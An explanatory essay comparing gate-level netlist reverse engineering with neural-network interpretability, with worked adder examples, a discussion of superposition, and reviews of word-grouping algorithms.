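# Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering and Neural Network Interpretability

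## What a netlist and a neural network each hide from the analyst

A gate-level netlist lists a digital circuit's logic gates, its storage elements and the wires between them. Hardly any engineer writes one by hand. Chip designers describe their work in terms of numbers, sums and registers, and software translates the description into gates, discarding most of what made it readable. Reverse engineers try to recover the circuit's purpose and organisation from the netlist alone.

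Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks, face a similar problem. They can read every number in a network, but they lack an account of its computation in terms a person can follow. The resemblance would be useful if it held up, because hardware researchers have spent more than two decades developing algorithms for their version of the problem, and they can often test those algorithms on designs whose original description they still have.

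### One adder, from RTL to gates

A logic gate turns one or more input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. Gates have no memory, so chips store bits in flip-flops, each of which holds one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next.

Engineers prefer to think in larger units. At the register-transfer level, or RTL, they write in terms of multi-bit registers and the operations between them. A register is a row of flip-flops that together hold a word, meaning an ordered group of bits that carries one value. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, adding two 4-bit numbers and storing the result takes two lines:

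```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (load) total <= a + b;
```

On each clock tick, if the signal `load` is 1, the register `total` takes the value of `a + b`. Otherwise it keeps its old value.

Synthesis, the automatic translation of RTL into optimized gates, has no "plus" gate to work with. One standard solution is to add the way a child does on paper, column by column, carrying as it goes:

```
sum[i]     = a[i] XOR b[i] XOR carry[i]
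carry[i+1] = (a[i] AND b[i]) OR (carry[i] AND (a[i] XOR b[i]))
```

Small functions that repeat like this, once per bit, are bitslices. The two middle columns need five gates each. The lowest column has no incoming carry and needs two, and so does the top one, whose outgoing carry has nowhere to go. That makes 14 gates. Each of the four flip-flops also gets a multiplexer, a selector that passes on either the new sum bit or the old stored bit, depending on `load`. The column for bit 1 might end up looking like this:

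```
n17 = XOR(n3, n9)
n40 = MUX(n2, n12, n22)
n08 = AND(n3, n9)
n05 = OR(n08, n31)
n12 = DFF(n40)
n31 = AND(n17, n14)
n22 = XOR(n17, n14)
```

Here `n2` was `load` in the RTL, `n12` is one bit of `total`, and `n14` is the carry from the next lower bit. An analyst without the RTL gets these seven lines scattered among 22, or among several hundred thousand, with nothing to match the net names to the original signals.

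Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2017) write in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that the analyst has to work without names and comments, module boundaries, and the hierarchy that nests modules inside one another. (A module is a group of gates that does one job and can be described separately from the rest.) A netlist without any of these is called flattened. If the adder were part of an arithmetic unit inside a processor, nothing in the 22 lines would mark where the adder ends and the rest of the arithmetic unit begins.

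*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) points out that data types also disappear, and with them the order of the bits. The netlist has four flip-flops but doesn't show that they form one number or which of them holds the lowest bit. In an adder, the order shows in the fan-in cones. A signal's fan-in cone is everything that can influence it, traced back to the nearest inputs or flip-flops. The cone for the lowest bit of `total` holds one gate and a multiplexer, while the cone for the top bit holds eleven gates and a multiplexer, because a carry can travel all the way up. In a register that only stores its input, the cones don't differ in this way.

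Synthesis also merges logic across module boundaries and duplicates gates that drive many others, so one RTL operation can take very different forms in two places. If `b` is always 1, for example, the adder becomes a counter, its 14 gates shrink to six, and a search for the five-gate column above would find nothing. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) illustrates the gap between RTL and netlist with this same case, in which an engineer's `counter + 1` becomes a chain of XOR and AND gates.

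The `load` signal belongs to the control logic, which decides when each transformation of the data happens, while the adder belongs to the datapath, which carries out the transformations. Both parts are easy to see in a 175-gate multiplier from a standard set of test circuits. According to *ISCAS-89 s344/s349 4x4 Add-Shift Multiplier*, it contains a 4-bit adder, 16 multiplexers and 15 flip-flops, and a 3-bit counter controls the circuit. The circuit loads a number at count 0, adds and shifts from 1 to 4, and raises a "ready" line and stops at 5. An analyst who found the adder but missed the counter would see that the circuit adds without realizing that it multiplies.

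The regular, repetitive datapath can make up most of a chip's gates, and it is easier to find than the irregular control logic. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) warns that counting correctly identified gates can therefore be a misleading measure of success, since the control logic probably holds more of the information.

### Where netlists come from, and who wants them

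Getting a netlist out of a finished chip usually means destroying the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how technicians remove the package, often with acid, then strip the silicon layer by layer and image each layer under an electron microscope. Software stitches the images together, identifies transistors and wires, and traces the connections. A speck of dust or an uneven polish can introduce wiring errors into the netlist, yet almost all the analysis algorithms in the survey assume it is error-free.

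A netlist is easier to recover from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose function depends on a configuration file called the bitstream. An analyst who knows the file format can convert the bitstream back into gates. Klix and colleagues did this with an FPGA in the iPhone 7, which Apple's firmware calls Maggie. The bitstream came unencrypted with the phone's firmware and yielded 5,046 gates, 1,342 of them flip-flops. Thirty-six connections lacked a source or a destination, and the team repaired them by hand once they understood the surrounding logic. Recovery is sometimes unnecessary, because a foundry that manufactures a chip may already have its netlist.

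One reason to analyse a netlist is to check for hardware Trojans, malicious circuitry that someone has secretly added during design or manufacture. *HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the open-source analysis tool of the same name. A Trojan in an encryption circuit leaks the secret key when a particular message comes in. The tool locates the encryption logic, groups the flip-flops back into registers and draws the connections between them. The drawing shows a path from the key register to the encrypted output that should not exist, which the analyst still has to examine by hand. Other analysts look for security flaws or for evidence that a competitor has copied a patented design, and thieves use the same methods to copy designs.

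### Four steps from gates to meaning

The first systematic academic studies date from 1999. *ISCAS High-Level Models*, by Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes at the University of Michigan, published readable versions of benchmark circuits that other researchers had used for years only as gate-level netlists. Azriel and colleagues describe the methods as mostly manual. The Michigan group looked for standard parts from manufacturers' data books, then for further copies of blocks they had already identified, and then followed shared control signals. One benchmark was already known to be a multiplier, and the group discovered how it was organised; according to *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier*, its 2,406 gates form a grid of 240 adder cells. The same year, *Understanding integrated circuits*, by Chisholm, Eckmann and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, set out a way to turn a gate-level netlist into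 a description in modules. In the laboratory's later patent, *Reverse engineering of integrated circuits* (2003), a human analyst makes repeated passes over the circuit, applying each software tool to the part of the job that suits it.

Karadağ and colleagues divide the work into four steps, which the small adder illustrates. *Partitioning* sorts gates into groups. Here, four flip-flops seem to belong together, as do 14 gates. *Module identification* gives each group a function, so the 14 gates become an adder. *Algorithmic recovery* recombines datapath and control to describe what happens over time: when `n2` is 1, the register takes the sum of the two inputs. *Sensemaking* is working out what the circuit is for. The sum might be a price, a memory address or the strength of a vibration, and an analyst can't tell which from the adder alone.

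Most research stops after module identification, which reduces what the field calls a "sea of gates" to a smaller but still large "sea of modules". The only approach to sensemaking that Karadağ and colleagues found was manual analysis by experts. The iPhone study by Klix and colleagues is one of the few to continue through sensemaking. They worked out from leaked schematics, firmware and patents that the chip drives the phone's vibration motor, and investigated its control logic largely by hand because no existing tool could handle it.

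Large language models have begun to move this boundary. Efe and colleagues cut a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of one group of related flip-flops, and gave each piece to a separate AI agent to rewrite as compact RTL. Proof software rejected any rewrite that did not behave exactly like the gates. Of 119 runs, 88 produced RTL that was provably equivalent to the netlist and had over 60% fewer Boolean operators. Giving a model the whole netlist at once worked in 7 of 152 attempts. The designs were small by industrial standards. The largest was a 20,794-gate subset of an old Intel processor, which an earlier version of the system recovered in one of two runs. The result goes well beyond labelling modules but still leaves sensemaking open, because the models make up the names in the recovered code and the equivalence proof does not test whether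 those names are right.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function to produce one output number. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the network's input. The weights correspond roughly to a chip's wiring, and the activations to the signals on its wires.

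Synthesis deletes names from a netlist, but a neural network never had them, because no engineer decided which neuron should do what. Training adjusted the weights until the errors became small. A hardware analyst can count on there having been a design, while an interpretability researcher has to find out whether the network has anything like one. The researcher can see the network's activations, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to people.

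Researchers hope to find features in those numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a famous person in a text. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some neurons in image models work this way, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

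Elhage and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that a feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations. The activations of a hundred neurons are a point in a hundred-dimensional space, and a feature's direction in that space need not line up with any single neuron. Only a hundred directions can be exactly perpendicular there, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. A network that tolerates a little interference can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, which they call superposition.

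The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Each feature is 0 when absent and between 0 and 1 when present, and the network has to reconstruct both from the neuron's activation. One solution is to use opposite weights, +1 and −1, so that the activation is h = x₁ − x₂, which can be negative because this neuron has no ReLU. The output side then estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These estimates are correct when only one feature is present. For example, they are 0.8 and 0 when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, and 0 and 0.6 when x₂ is 0.6 and x₁ is absent. When both features are present at those values, h is 0.2 and the estimates are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong.

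Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the features coincide. Say each one is present with probability p, independently of the other, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that ignores the second feature altogether makes an average squared error of p/3. Sharing the neuron costs p²/3. For features that turn up a tenth of the time, sharing is ten times better. (The trained models also learn constant offsets, which tilt the comparison back towards ignoring a feature when features are common.)

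Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in training. Given five features to represent in two dimensions, their model kept only the two most important when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues used tiny networks and artificial data, and say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

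A network circuit is a set of features or neurons, with their connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x if the first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models could compute absolute values even for features in superposition. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long had the main aim of breaking whole networks down into features and circuits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more of its effort to work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

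Researchers disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic evidence, which was that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to make sense. He blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, find that individual neurons have short descriptions that predict when they will fire. Cammarata labels his essay a working hypothesis. The dispute matters for the comparison with hardware because a netlist analyst already knows that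 the basic parts are gates. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers can start from neurons in much the same way, but if superposition is widespread, they have to find the parts before they can group them.

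## The argument that netlists are a closer comparison than compiled programs

Interpretability researchers usually compare their work to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run but a person can hardly read. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared neural networks to compiled programs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) and called this "quite a deep analogy". He matched a network's parameters (its weights and constants) to the binary, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to the processor, and its activations to the contents of memory. He starts from the fact that nobody can understand a large function by going through its inputs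 one at a time. A 32-bit adder, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, yet it can be built from 154 gates. A program's code is a similarly compact description, and a network's parameters, though they may number hundreds of billions, are at least a finite one.

A line of code such as `y = x + 5` means little until the reader knows what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers generally don't have the variable names, so they must divide the program's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah sees an almost identical challenge in dividing a network's activations into features. The task is easier in software because processor operations act on whole bytes, so most bytes hold a single thing. Functions like ReLU, which act on one neuron at a time, similarly make features more likely to line up with neurons, but many neurons still respond to mixtures of features. Olah considers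 finding a network's variables arguably the central task of interpretability.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave a more mixed view in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), his notes of a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. The two found plenty in common between the fields, such as looking for telltale patterns and working outwards from them. But the notes record a "big disanalogy" in that software represents its inputs in easy, standard ways, while finding out how a network represents things is very hard. For example, Yona knows beforehand that a program that opens image files must decompress them, and that decompression involves a lot of multiplication of fractional numbers, which is rare elsewhere. If the image-loading code calls a block of code that does such multiplication, that block is very likely the decompressor.

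If Yona is right, the software analogy is weakest on the point where Olah relies on it most. A hardware comparison seems closer here, because a netlist analyst does have to discover that four flip-flops hold one number. Yona mentions hardware only in connection with attacks on a running chip, such as reducing a processor's power so that it can still add but can't read the stored password.

### The case for netlists

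The argument that netlists are the better comparison has four premises, of which the last two build on the others:

1. A netlist and a neural network are both graphs of simple units working in parallel, while a binary is a sequence of instructions.
2. Both lack internal boundaries and names, while binaries usually contain traces of functions and data types.
3. Sorting units into meaningful groups is therefore the main task in both.
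4. Algorithms that group gates should therefore also work, with some adaptation, on neurons.

This is an argument to test rather than an established position. The closest published work relates chips to brains. Louis Scheffer spent more than two decades improving microchip design before turning to the wiring between the brain's neurons, according to the research institute Janelia. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a chip as a stand-in for a brain. They applied the methods of neuroscience to the netlist of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari console.

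### Parallel units and sequences of instructions

Jonas and Kording justify their choice partly by arguing that chips and brains both consist of many simple, stereotyped units wired together. They add that the chip is easier to study because it is deterministic, they have its complete wiring, and they can run any experiment on it. An artificial network normally shares all these advantages, so it resembles a chip more than a brain does.

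Individual neurons can also act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it is an AND gate. ReLU(1 − a) is a NOT gate. Since AND and NOT are enough to build every other gate, a network can copy any netlist that has no flip-flops, gate by gate.

Going the other way is much less tidy. A table with four rows says everything there is to say about a two-input gate. A neuron's formula is just as exact, but a neuron with a hundred inputs would need a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows even if every input were only 0 or 1. And the inputs are usually not 0 or 1. A wire carries one bit, while an activation is a number, which a chip would need a whole word to carry. The benchmark multiplier C6288 needs over 2,000 gates for one multiplication, and a neuron with a hundred inputs does a hundred. (Multiplying by a fixed weight takes fewer gates,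 but still far more than one.)

In hardware terms, then, a neuron is closer to a sizeable piece of datapath than to a gate. With hardware added, Olah's table of correspondences looks like this:

| Compiled program | Neural network | Netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | Gates and wiring |
| Processor | Architecture | The same gates and wiring |
| Contents of memory | Activations | Signals on wires, bits in flip-flops |
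| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | Word |

The bottom row counts against the hardware comparison. A netlist analyst must first group bits into numbers, whereas a network's values are already numbers. However, the interpretability researcher lacks the analyst's short list of parts whose behaviour is fully understood.

Netlists and compiled programs also differ less than this argument suggests. Decompilers, which turn binaries back into something like source code, routinely convert a sequence of instructions into a graph of which values feed which others. Neural networks have a sequence too, since their layers run in a fixed order. Some systems have both a netlist and a program. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied played Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with the same wiring, depending on the instructions in its memory.

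### Missing boundaries and names

A function name that survives compilation can help a software analyst find the code they are looking for. Yona's example is finding the part of Photoshop that checks serial numbers. A wrong number brings up a pop-up window, which the program creates by calling a function whose real name, MessageBoxA, the analyst can see. The analyst sets a breakpoint, which halts the program, at every call that creates a pop-up, then enters a wrong number. The program halts at the call responsible, and the list of functions still waiting for that call to finish leads back to the serial number check. Neither a flattened netlist nor a neural network has anything like MessageBoxA inside it.

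Many binaries contain fewer clues than that. Developers can strip a binary, which means deleting its table of names, and an optimizing compiler may merge small functions into larger ones. Yona's hard case is a binary taken from an internet router, where the analyst may not know the operating system, the programming language or even the type of processor. The analyst can then only look for regularities that any such program must have, like loops and movements of data in memory. This is similar to searching a netlist for repeated patterns of gates.

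Netlists and neural networks also give a reverse engineer some clues. Karadağ and colleagues note that related gates often sit close together on a chip, and some FPGA parts have word-wide connections that reveal the grouping. A neural network is divided into layers, and a language model's inputs and outputs are readable text. Olah points out that for a few very simple language models, researchers can describe every operation in terms of those inputs and outputs and avoid the hidden variables. Efe and colleagues withheld such help from their AI agents by removing even the names of the netlist's inputs and outputs.

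So the premise is true of typical binaries but much weaker for stripped ones. Even a stripped binary shows where some functions begin, because a call instruction contains the address of the function it calls. Nothing in a list of gates or a table of weights marks where a computation begins.

### Grouping as the main task

Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2014) describe missing module boundaries as the key challenge in analysing a netlist. Their algorithms cut out candidate portions and try to identify them, turning an unstructured netlist into one made of components such as register files, counters and adders. Interpretability starts similarly. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, which begins by breaking the network into smaller parts.

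But "grouping" means different things in the two fields. A netlist analyst mostly assigns gates to modules, since each gate usually belongs to only one. If superposition is widespread, an interpretability researcher must first separate the features that share neurons before grouping anything. And since no one designed the network's internal structure, there may be no correct grouping to recover.

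Olah separates features from modules for a related reason. He considers features the thing that makes interpretability possible at all, while modules may make it easier. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". In hardware, the gates and the bits they work on are understood from the start, so most of the effort goes into grouping bits into words and gates into modules. A hardware method for finding modules might therefore work well on a network without identifying its features, which is Olah's central task.

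Many analysts don't want to understand an entire program or netlist, so grouping all of its parts matters less to them. Yona regards reverse engineering a whole program as a massive waste of time. Some hardware analysts likewise want only one thing from a netlist, such as a good place to inject a fault. Others need more than grouping, because finding vulnerabilities requires insight beyond the word level, as Karadağ and colleagues note. Grouping may be the main task in the hardware literature partly because it is the task researchers have learned to automate.

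### Shared tasks and shared cues

Only the last premise has practical consequences, and it has the biggest gap, because two problems can have the same form even when the evidence needed to solve one is missing from the other.

Grouping algorithms for netlists rely on patterns that result from how chips are designed, several of which Karadağ and colleagues describe. The bits of a word usually undergo the same computation, so the logic around each bit is similar. The bits also tend to share control signals, as the four bits of the adder's register share `load`, and to connect to the same neighbouring registers. Modules are often more densely connected inside than to their surroundings. Physical position also helps when the analyst has it.

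In an ordinary network layer, most of these cues are absent or uninformative:

- *Shared neighbours.* Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. By this cue, a layer of a thousand neurons is one group.
- *Dense connections.* A wire between two gates is either there or not. Between two fully connected layers every possible connection is there, so the analyst has to use the sizes of the weights and decide how large counts as connected.
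- *Position.* Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output exactly as it was. The order of the neurons therefore need not mean anything.
- *Repeated computation.* Engineers build a 32-bit operation out of near-identical slices because that is how arithmetic on bits works. Training is under no such obligation. Some image networks do apply the same weights at every position in the picture, but their designers put that repetition there and documented it, so nobody needs an algorithm to find it.

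The choice of cue matters even within hardware. Efe and colleagues tried five ways of dividing a netlist for their AI agents. Conventional graph partitions and cuts at registers made each task smaller but did not lead to recovery. Only pieces built around groups of related flip-flops worked. The grouping program starts with all the flip-flops together and repeatedly separates those with different enable signals, different connections to inputs and outputs, or different dependencies on other groups, until nothing changes. The four flip-flops behind `load` would stay together, while a counter with its own enable signal would split off. Since recovery can fail on a netlist when the cut is wrong, there is little reason to expect a cut designed for netlists to suit a neural network.

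Netlist reverse engineering methods also have trouble with realistic hardware. Many need hand-tuned thresholds, according to Karadağ and colleagues, and some researchers have tested their methods only on netlists where synthesis had not merged logic across module boundaries. A trained network would be a harder test than a netlist with merged logic.

An algorithm can return results that look meaningful even when it runs on the wrong kind of object. Jonas and Kording discuss an example in which other researchers applied a neuroscience method, which sorts neurons into types by their connections, to part of the 6502. The method produced several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of these groups had real functions, with one made up of the transistors that store state and another controlling how three registers connect to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording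 nevertheless judge that the result is far from explaining how the processor works.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment with misleading results. Each of the chip's transistors was disabled in turn to see whether three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to simple parts like adders, which one game happened to need and the others didn't. Interpretability researchers often switch off neurons in the same way, and might be tempted to name a neuron after the behaviour that stops.

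Interpretability researchers can still borrow methods from netlist reverse engineering. Clustering by connections needs only a graph, which a researcher can make from a neural network's weights. But success on chips doesn't show that the clusters mean something in a neural network, so researchers have to test that on neural networks.

### Three meanings of "closer"

Netlists could be closer to neural networks than binaries are in the problem they pose, in the methods that solve it, or in what counts as success. The first three premises concern the problem and give netlists a modest advantage, mainly over binaries that still contain names. The fourth concerns methods, where the advantage is unproven. None of the premises concerns what counts as success, and software may be the better comparison in that respect.

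Software analysts rarely aim to decompile a whole program. Their work is usually done once they find the vulnerability or the serial-number check. Nanda was surprised to learn this but recognised the attitude, because much of his own aim in studying a network is to find the parts relevant to one task.

Hardware researchers can set a stricter standard. The equivalence proof that Efe and colleagues require covers every possible input, but a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass it too, so they also measure compression:

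```
R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the answer / Boolean operators in the netlist)
```

A copy scores 0%, and an answer that uses only higher-level operations scores 100%. The measure is imperfect because an answer can also avoid Boolean operators by listing outputs in a long table. Efe and colleagues check for such tables separately.

Interpretability has no comparable standard for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the network circuits researchers extract may capture only part of what a model computes. It can also be difficult to show that these circuits are sufficient to explain the behaviour. *InterpBench* (2024) explains that extraction methods are hard to test because nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter. It therefore trains small networks to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of naturally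 trained networks. Jonas and Kording had recommended the microprocessor to neuroscientists for much the same purpose, since they could test their methods on a system whose workings were already known.

For ordinary language models, researchers resort to comparing behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses published circuits as reference points but doesn't assume they are the best available, and it accepts a different circuit that reproduces the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour.

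A behavioural standard is weaker than a proof because it covers only the inputs that were tested. For example, OR and XOR give the same output unless both inputs are 1. If a researcher is trying to establish which of them a network computes from two features, and those features never occur together in the test data, both explanations will fit the data perfectly. An equivalence check on a netlist would distinguish them because it covers every possible input, including the case where both are 1.

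## Grouping single-bit signals into words

An analyst who can show that 32 flip-flops hold one number can treat them as a single register. If every register were 32 bits wide, a netlist with 22,000 flip-flops would shrink to about 700 registers. Analysts look for these groups using cues such as repetition, shared control, shared neighbours and position on the chip. Each cue fails on some designs, and newer methods tend to combine several.

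### Repeated slices

Arithmetic is a good place to start because the columns of an adder all compute the same small functions. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan and colleagues search for these functions with cut enumeration, a technique borrowed from synthesis. They search for functions rather than fixed patterns of gates because synthesis can build one function in many ways.

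A cut of a signal is a set of signals in its fan-in cone whose values together determine its value. The cut is k-feasible if it has at most k members. Every signal has a trivial cut containing only itself. To find the others, the program takes one cut from each input of the gate driving the signal and keeps their union if it is k-feasible.

Four of the gates in column 1 of the 4-bit adder produce its outgoing carry, `n05`:

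```
n17 = XOR(n3, n9)
n08 = AND(n3, n9)
n31 = AND(n17, n14)
n05 = OR(n08, n31)
```

Here `n3` and `n9` are the two input bits for this column, and `n14` is the carry from the lowest column, an AND of that column's inputs `n6` and `n35`. The cuts build up from the inputs:

```
n14:  {n14}  {n6, n35}
n17:  {n17}  {n3, n9}
n08:  {n08}  {n3, n9}
n31:  {n31}  {n17, n14}  {n17, n6, n35}  {n3, n9, n14}  {n3, n9, n6, n35}
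```

Joining each of the two cuts of `n08` with each of the five cuts of `n31` gives ten cuts for `n05`, and the trivial cut brings the total to 11. The useful cut is {`n3`, `n9`, `n14`}. As a function of these three signals, `n05` is 1 whenever at least two of them are 1. This function, ab + bc + ca, is the carry function of any adder column that has an incoming carry. A version built from different gates would also match, as long as the same three signals still existed in the netlist.

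Subramanyan and colleagues allow cuts of up to six signals, which gives an average of 15 to 35 cuts per gate. The number of cuts rises steeply when larger cuts are allowed. The program has to ignore the order of the inputs, since ab + c and bc + a are the same function with the inputs relabelled. It puts two functions in one class if some reordering of the inputs makes their truth tables identical, then compares each class with a library of known slices.

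The analyst finds the carries by matching and orders the bits by following the wiring between the carries. `n05` is one of the three signals in the matching cut for the next carry, so column 2 comes after column 1. The two end columns are irregular, so only two carries in this adder match ab + bc + ca. The analyst uses the XOR gates that produce the sums to place the remaining bits, which gives four sum bits ordered from lowest to highest.

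The inputs are harder to group. Because a + b equals b + a, the adder alone doesn't show whether `n3` belongs to the first number or the second. Each of the four columns has one interchangeable pair, so there are eight ways to divide the inputs into two words. In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023), Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues suggest settling such cases by first grouping the flip-flops that supply the inputs.

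Slices can also share a signal instead of forming a chain. The four multiplexers in front of the register `total` all use `n2` as their select signal, so the program combines them into one 4-bit multiplexer. In a floating-point processor of 14,291 gates, Subramanyan and colleagues found 37 adders and subtractors by following chains and 140 multiplexers by looking for shared signals. These counts are from after an optimizer chose a set of modules that didn't overlap and covered as many gates as possible. The tool had initially proposed 2,887 multiplexers, because the same gate can be part of many matches.

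Searching for repeated bitslices fails when the slices have more than six inputs or don't connect in a regular pattern. An 8051 microcontroller in the same study has an 8-bit arithmetic unit that adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on its control inputs. The bitslice search could not find this unit, so the team had to match the whole unit instead.

On an FPGA, the repeated pattern may disappear because much of the logic sits in lookup tables, small memories that store a function's truth table. One table can absorb several gates that would be separate on an ordinary chip. But in the Xilinx chips that Narayanan and colleagues studied, carries run through dedicated carry elements that each handle four bits and have numbered pins. Following one element to the next recovers the whole chain, and the pin numbers give the bit order. Together with methods adapted from ordinary chips, this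 technique assigned between 34% and 100% of the elements in their test designs to a known operation or module.

### Following a known word through the logic

Once the analyst has identified one word, they can use it to find others, a technique called word propagation. *WordRev* (Li, Gascón and colleagues, 2013) used it as a central part of its approach to recover word-level structures from a chip of about 400,000 cells. Subramanyan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe how it works.

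The program simulates a small piece of the circuit, but each wire can take five values instead of two: 0, 1, D, not-D and X. D stands for the value of a bit in the known word, which may be 0 or 1, not-D for its opposite, and X for an unknown value. Gates combine these values by simple rules. For example, D AND 1 is D, while D AND 0 and 0 AND X are both 0, because an AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0.

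The adder's four sum bits are now a known word, and each feeds one of the multiplexers in front of `total`. The program sets the sum bits to D and the old stored bits to X, and tries both values of `n2`:

```
output = (NOT n2 AND old) OR (n2 AND sum)

n2 = 1:  (0 AND X) OR (1 AND D)  =  0 OR D  =  D
n2 = 0:  (1 AND X) OR (0 AND D)  =  X OR 0  =  X
```

When `n2` is 1, all four outputs are D, so the sum passes through unchanged. The four flip-flops behind the multiplexers therefore hold a word whose bits are in the same order as the sum's. Knowing the order is valuable because Subramanyan and colleagues could not determine it from the register alone. The analyst also learns that `n2` = 1 is the condition for loading. One simulation covers all 16 possible values of the sum.

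In a real netlist, the program has to guess where a word goes and which wires control it. It collects the gates that the word's bits drive and groups them by type and by the input port the bits connect to. Each group is a candidate for the next word. The possible control wires are those a short way back in the fan-in of every candidate bit. The program tries these three at a time, in every combination of 0 and 1, so ten possible control wires would require 960 short simulations. The candidate passes if every bit comes out as D or not-D. The same procedure can run backwards, from a known word to the words that feed it.

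The check is strict, but synthesis can easily disrupt the guess that comes before it. If synthesis merges one bit's multiplexer into a neighbouring gate, that bit no longer drives the same type of gate as the others and drops out of the candidate word. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018) reports a problem of this sort with WordRev, which found only four bits of six-bit words under one synthesis setting. WordRev's developers suspected that the method was sensitive to such settings.

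### Comparing the logic behind each bit

Meade and colleagues tried to group bits by how similar their fan-in cones are overall, which requires neither the library of functions that bitslice methods need nor the starting word that propagation needs. Their program, REWIND, picks an ungrouped signal at random and compares the tree of gates behind it with the tree behind every other ungrouped signal. Each comparison yields a similarity score between 0 and 1. Signals that score above a threshold join the first signal's word, and the program then picks a new starting signal.

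The little adder shows how this can go wrong. For bits 2 and 3, each multiplexer takes an input from an XOR gate fed by another XOR and an OR. Bit 1 has an AND instead of the OR because its incoming carry is simpler, and bit 0 has a single XOR connected directly to the inputs. Only bits 2 and 3 match exactly. A lower threshold would admit the other two, but might also admit bits of a different word.

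REBUS, a second program, uses the same similarity scores but starts from the circuit's input words and follows them forwards, comparing only signals that known words lead to. A third, REPCA, describes each signal with a list of numbers, such as how many gates lie within two or three steps in either direction and how far away the nearest flip-flop is. Many of these numbers are correlated, so REPCA applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of numbers along which the data vary most. It keeps three combinations, which makes each signal a point in three-dimensional space, and groups nearby points.

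Earlier studies had often reported coverage, the share of gates for which a tool offers an explanation. Subramanyan and colleagues reached between 45% and 93% on their eight main test designs. Meade and colleagues object that coverage doesn't show how much of the explanation is correct. They scored their own programs with normalized mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures agreement with the true grouping. For comparison they also grouped flip-flops by shared control signals alone. These are the average scores, with a range where they varied with how many gates back the program looked:

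| Netlist | Flip-flops | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 6,720 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| MSP430 processor | 734 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 578 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 |
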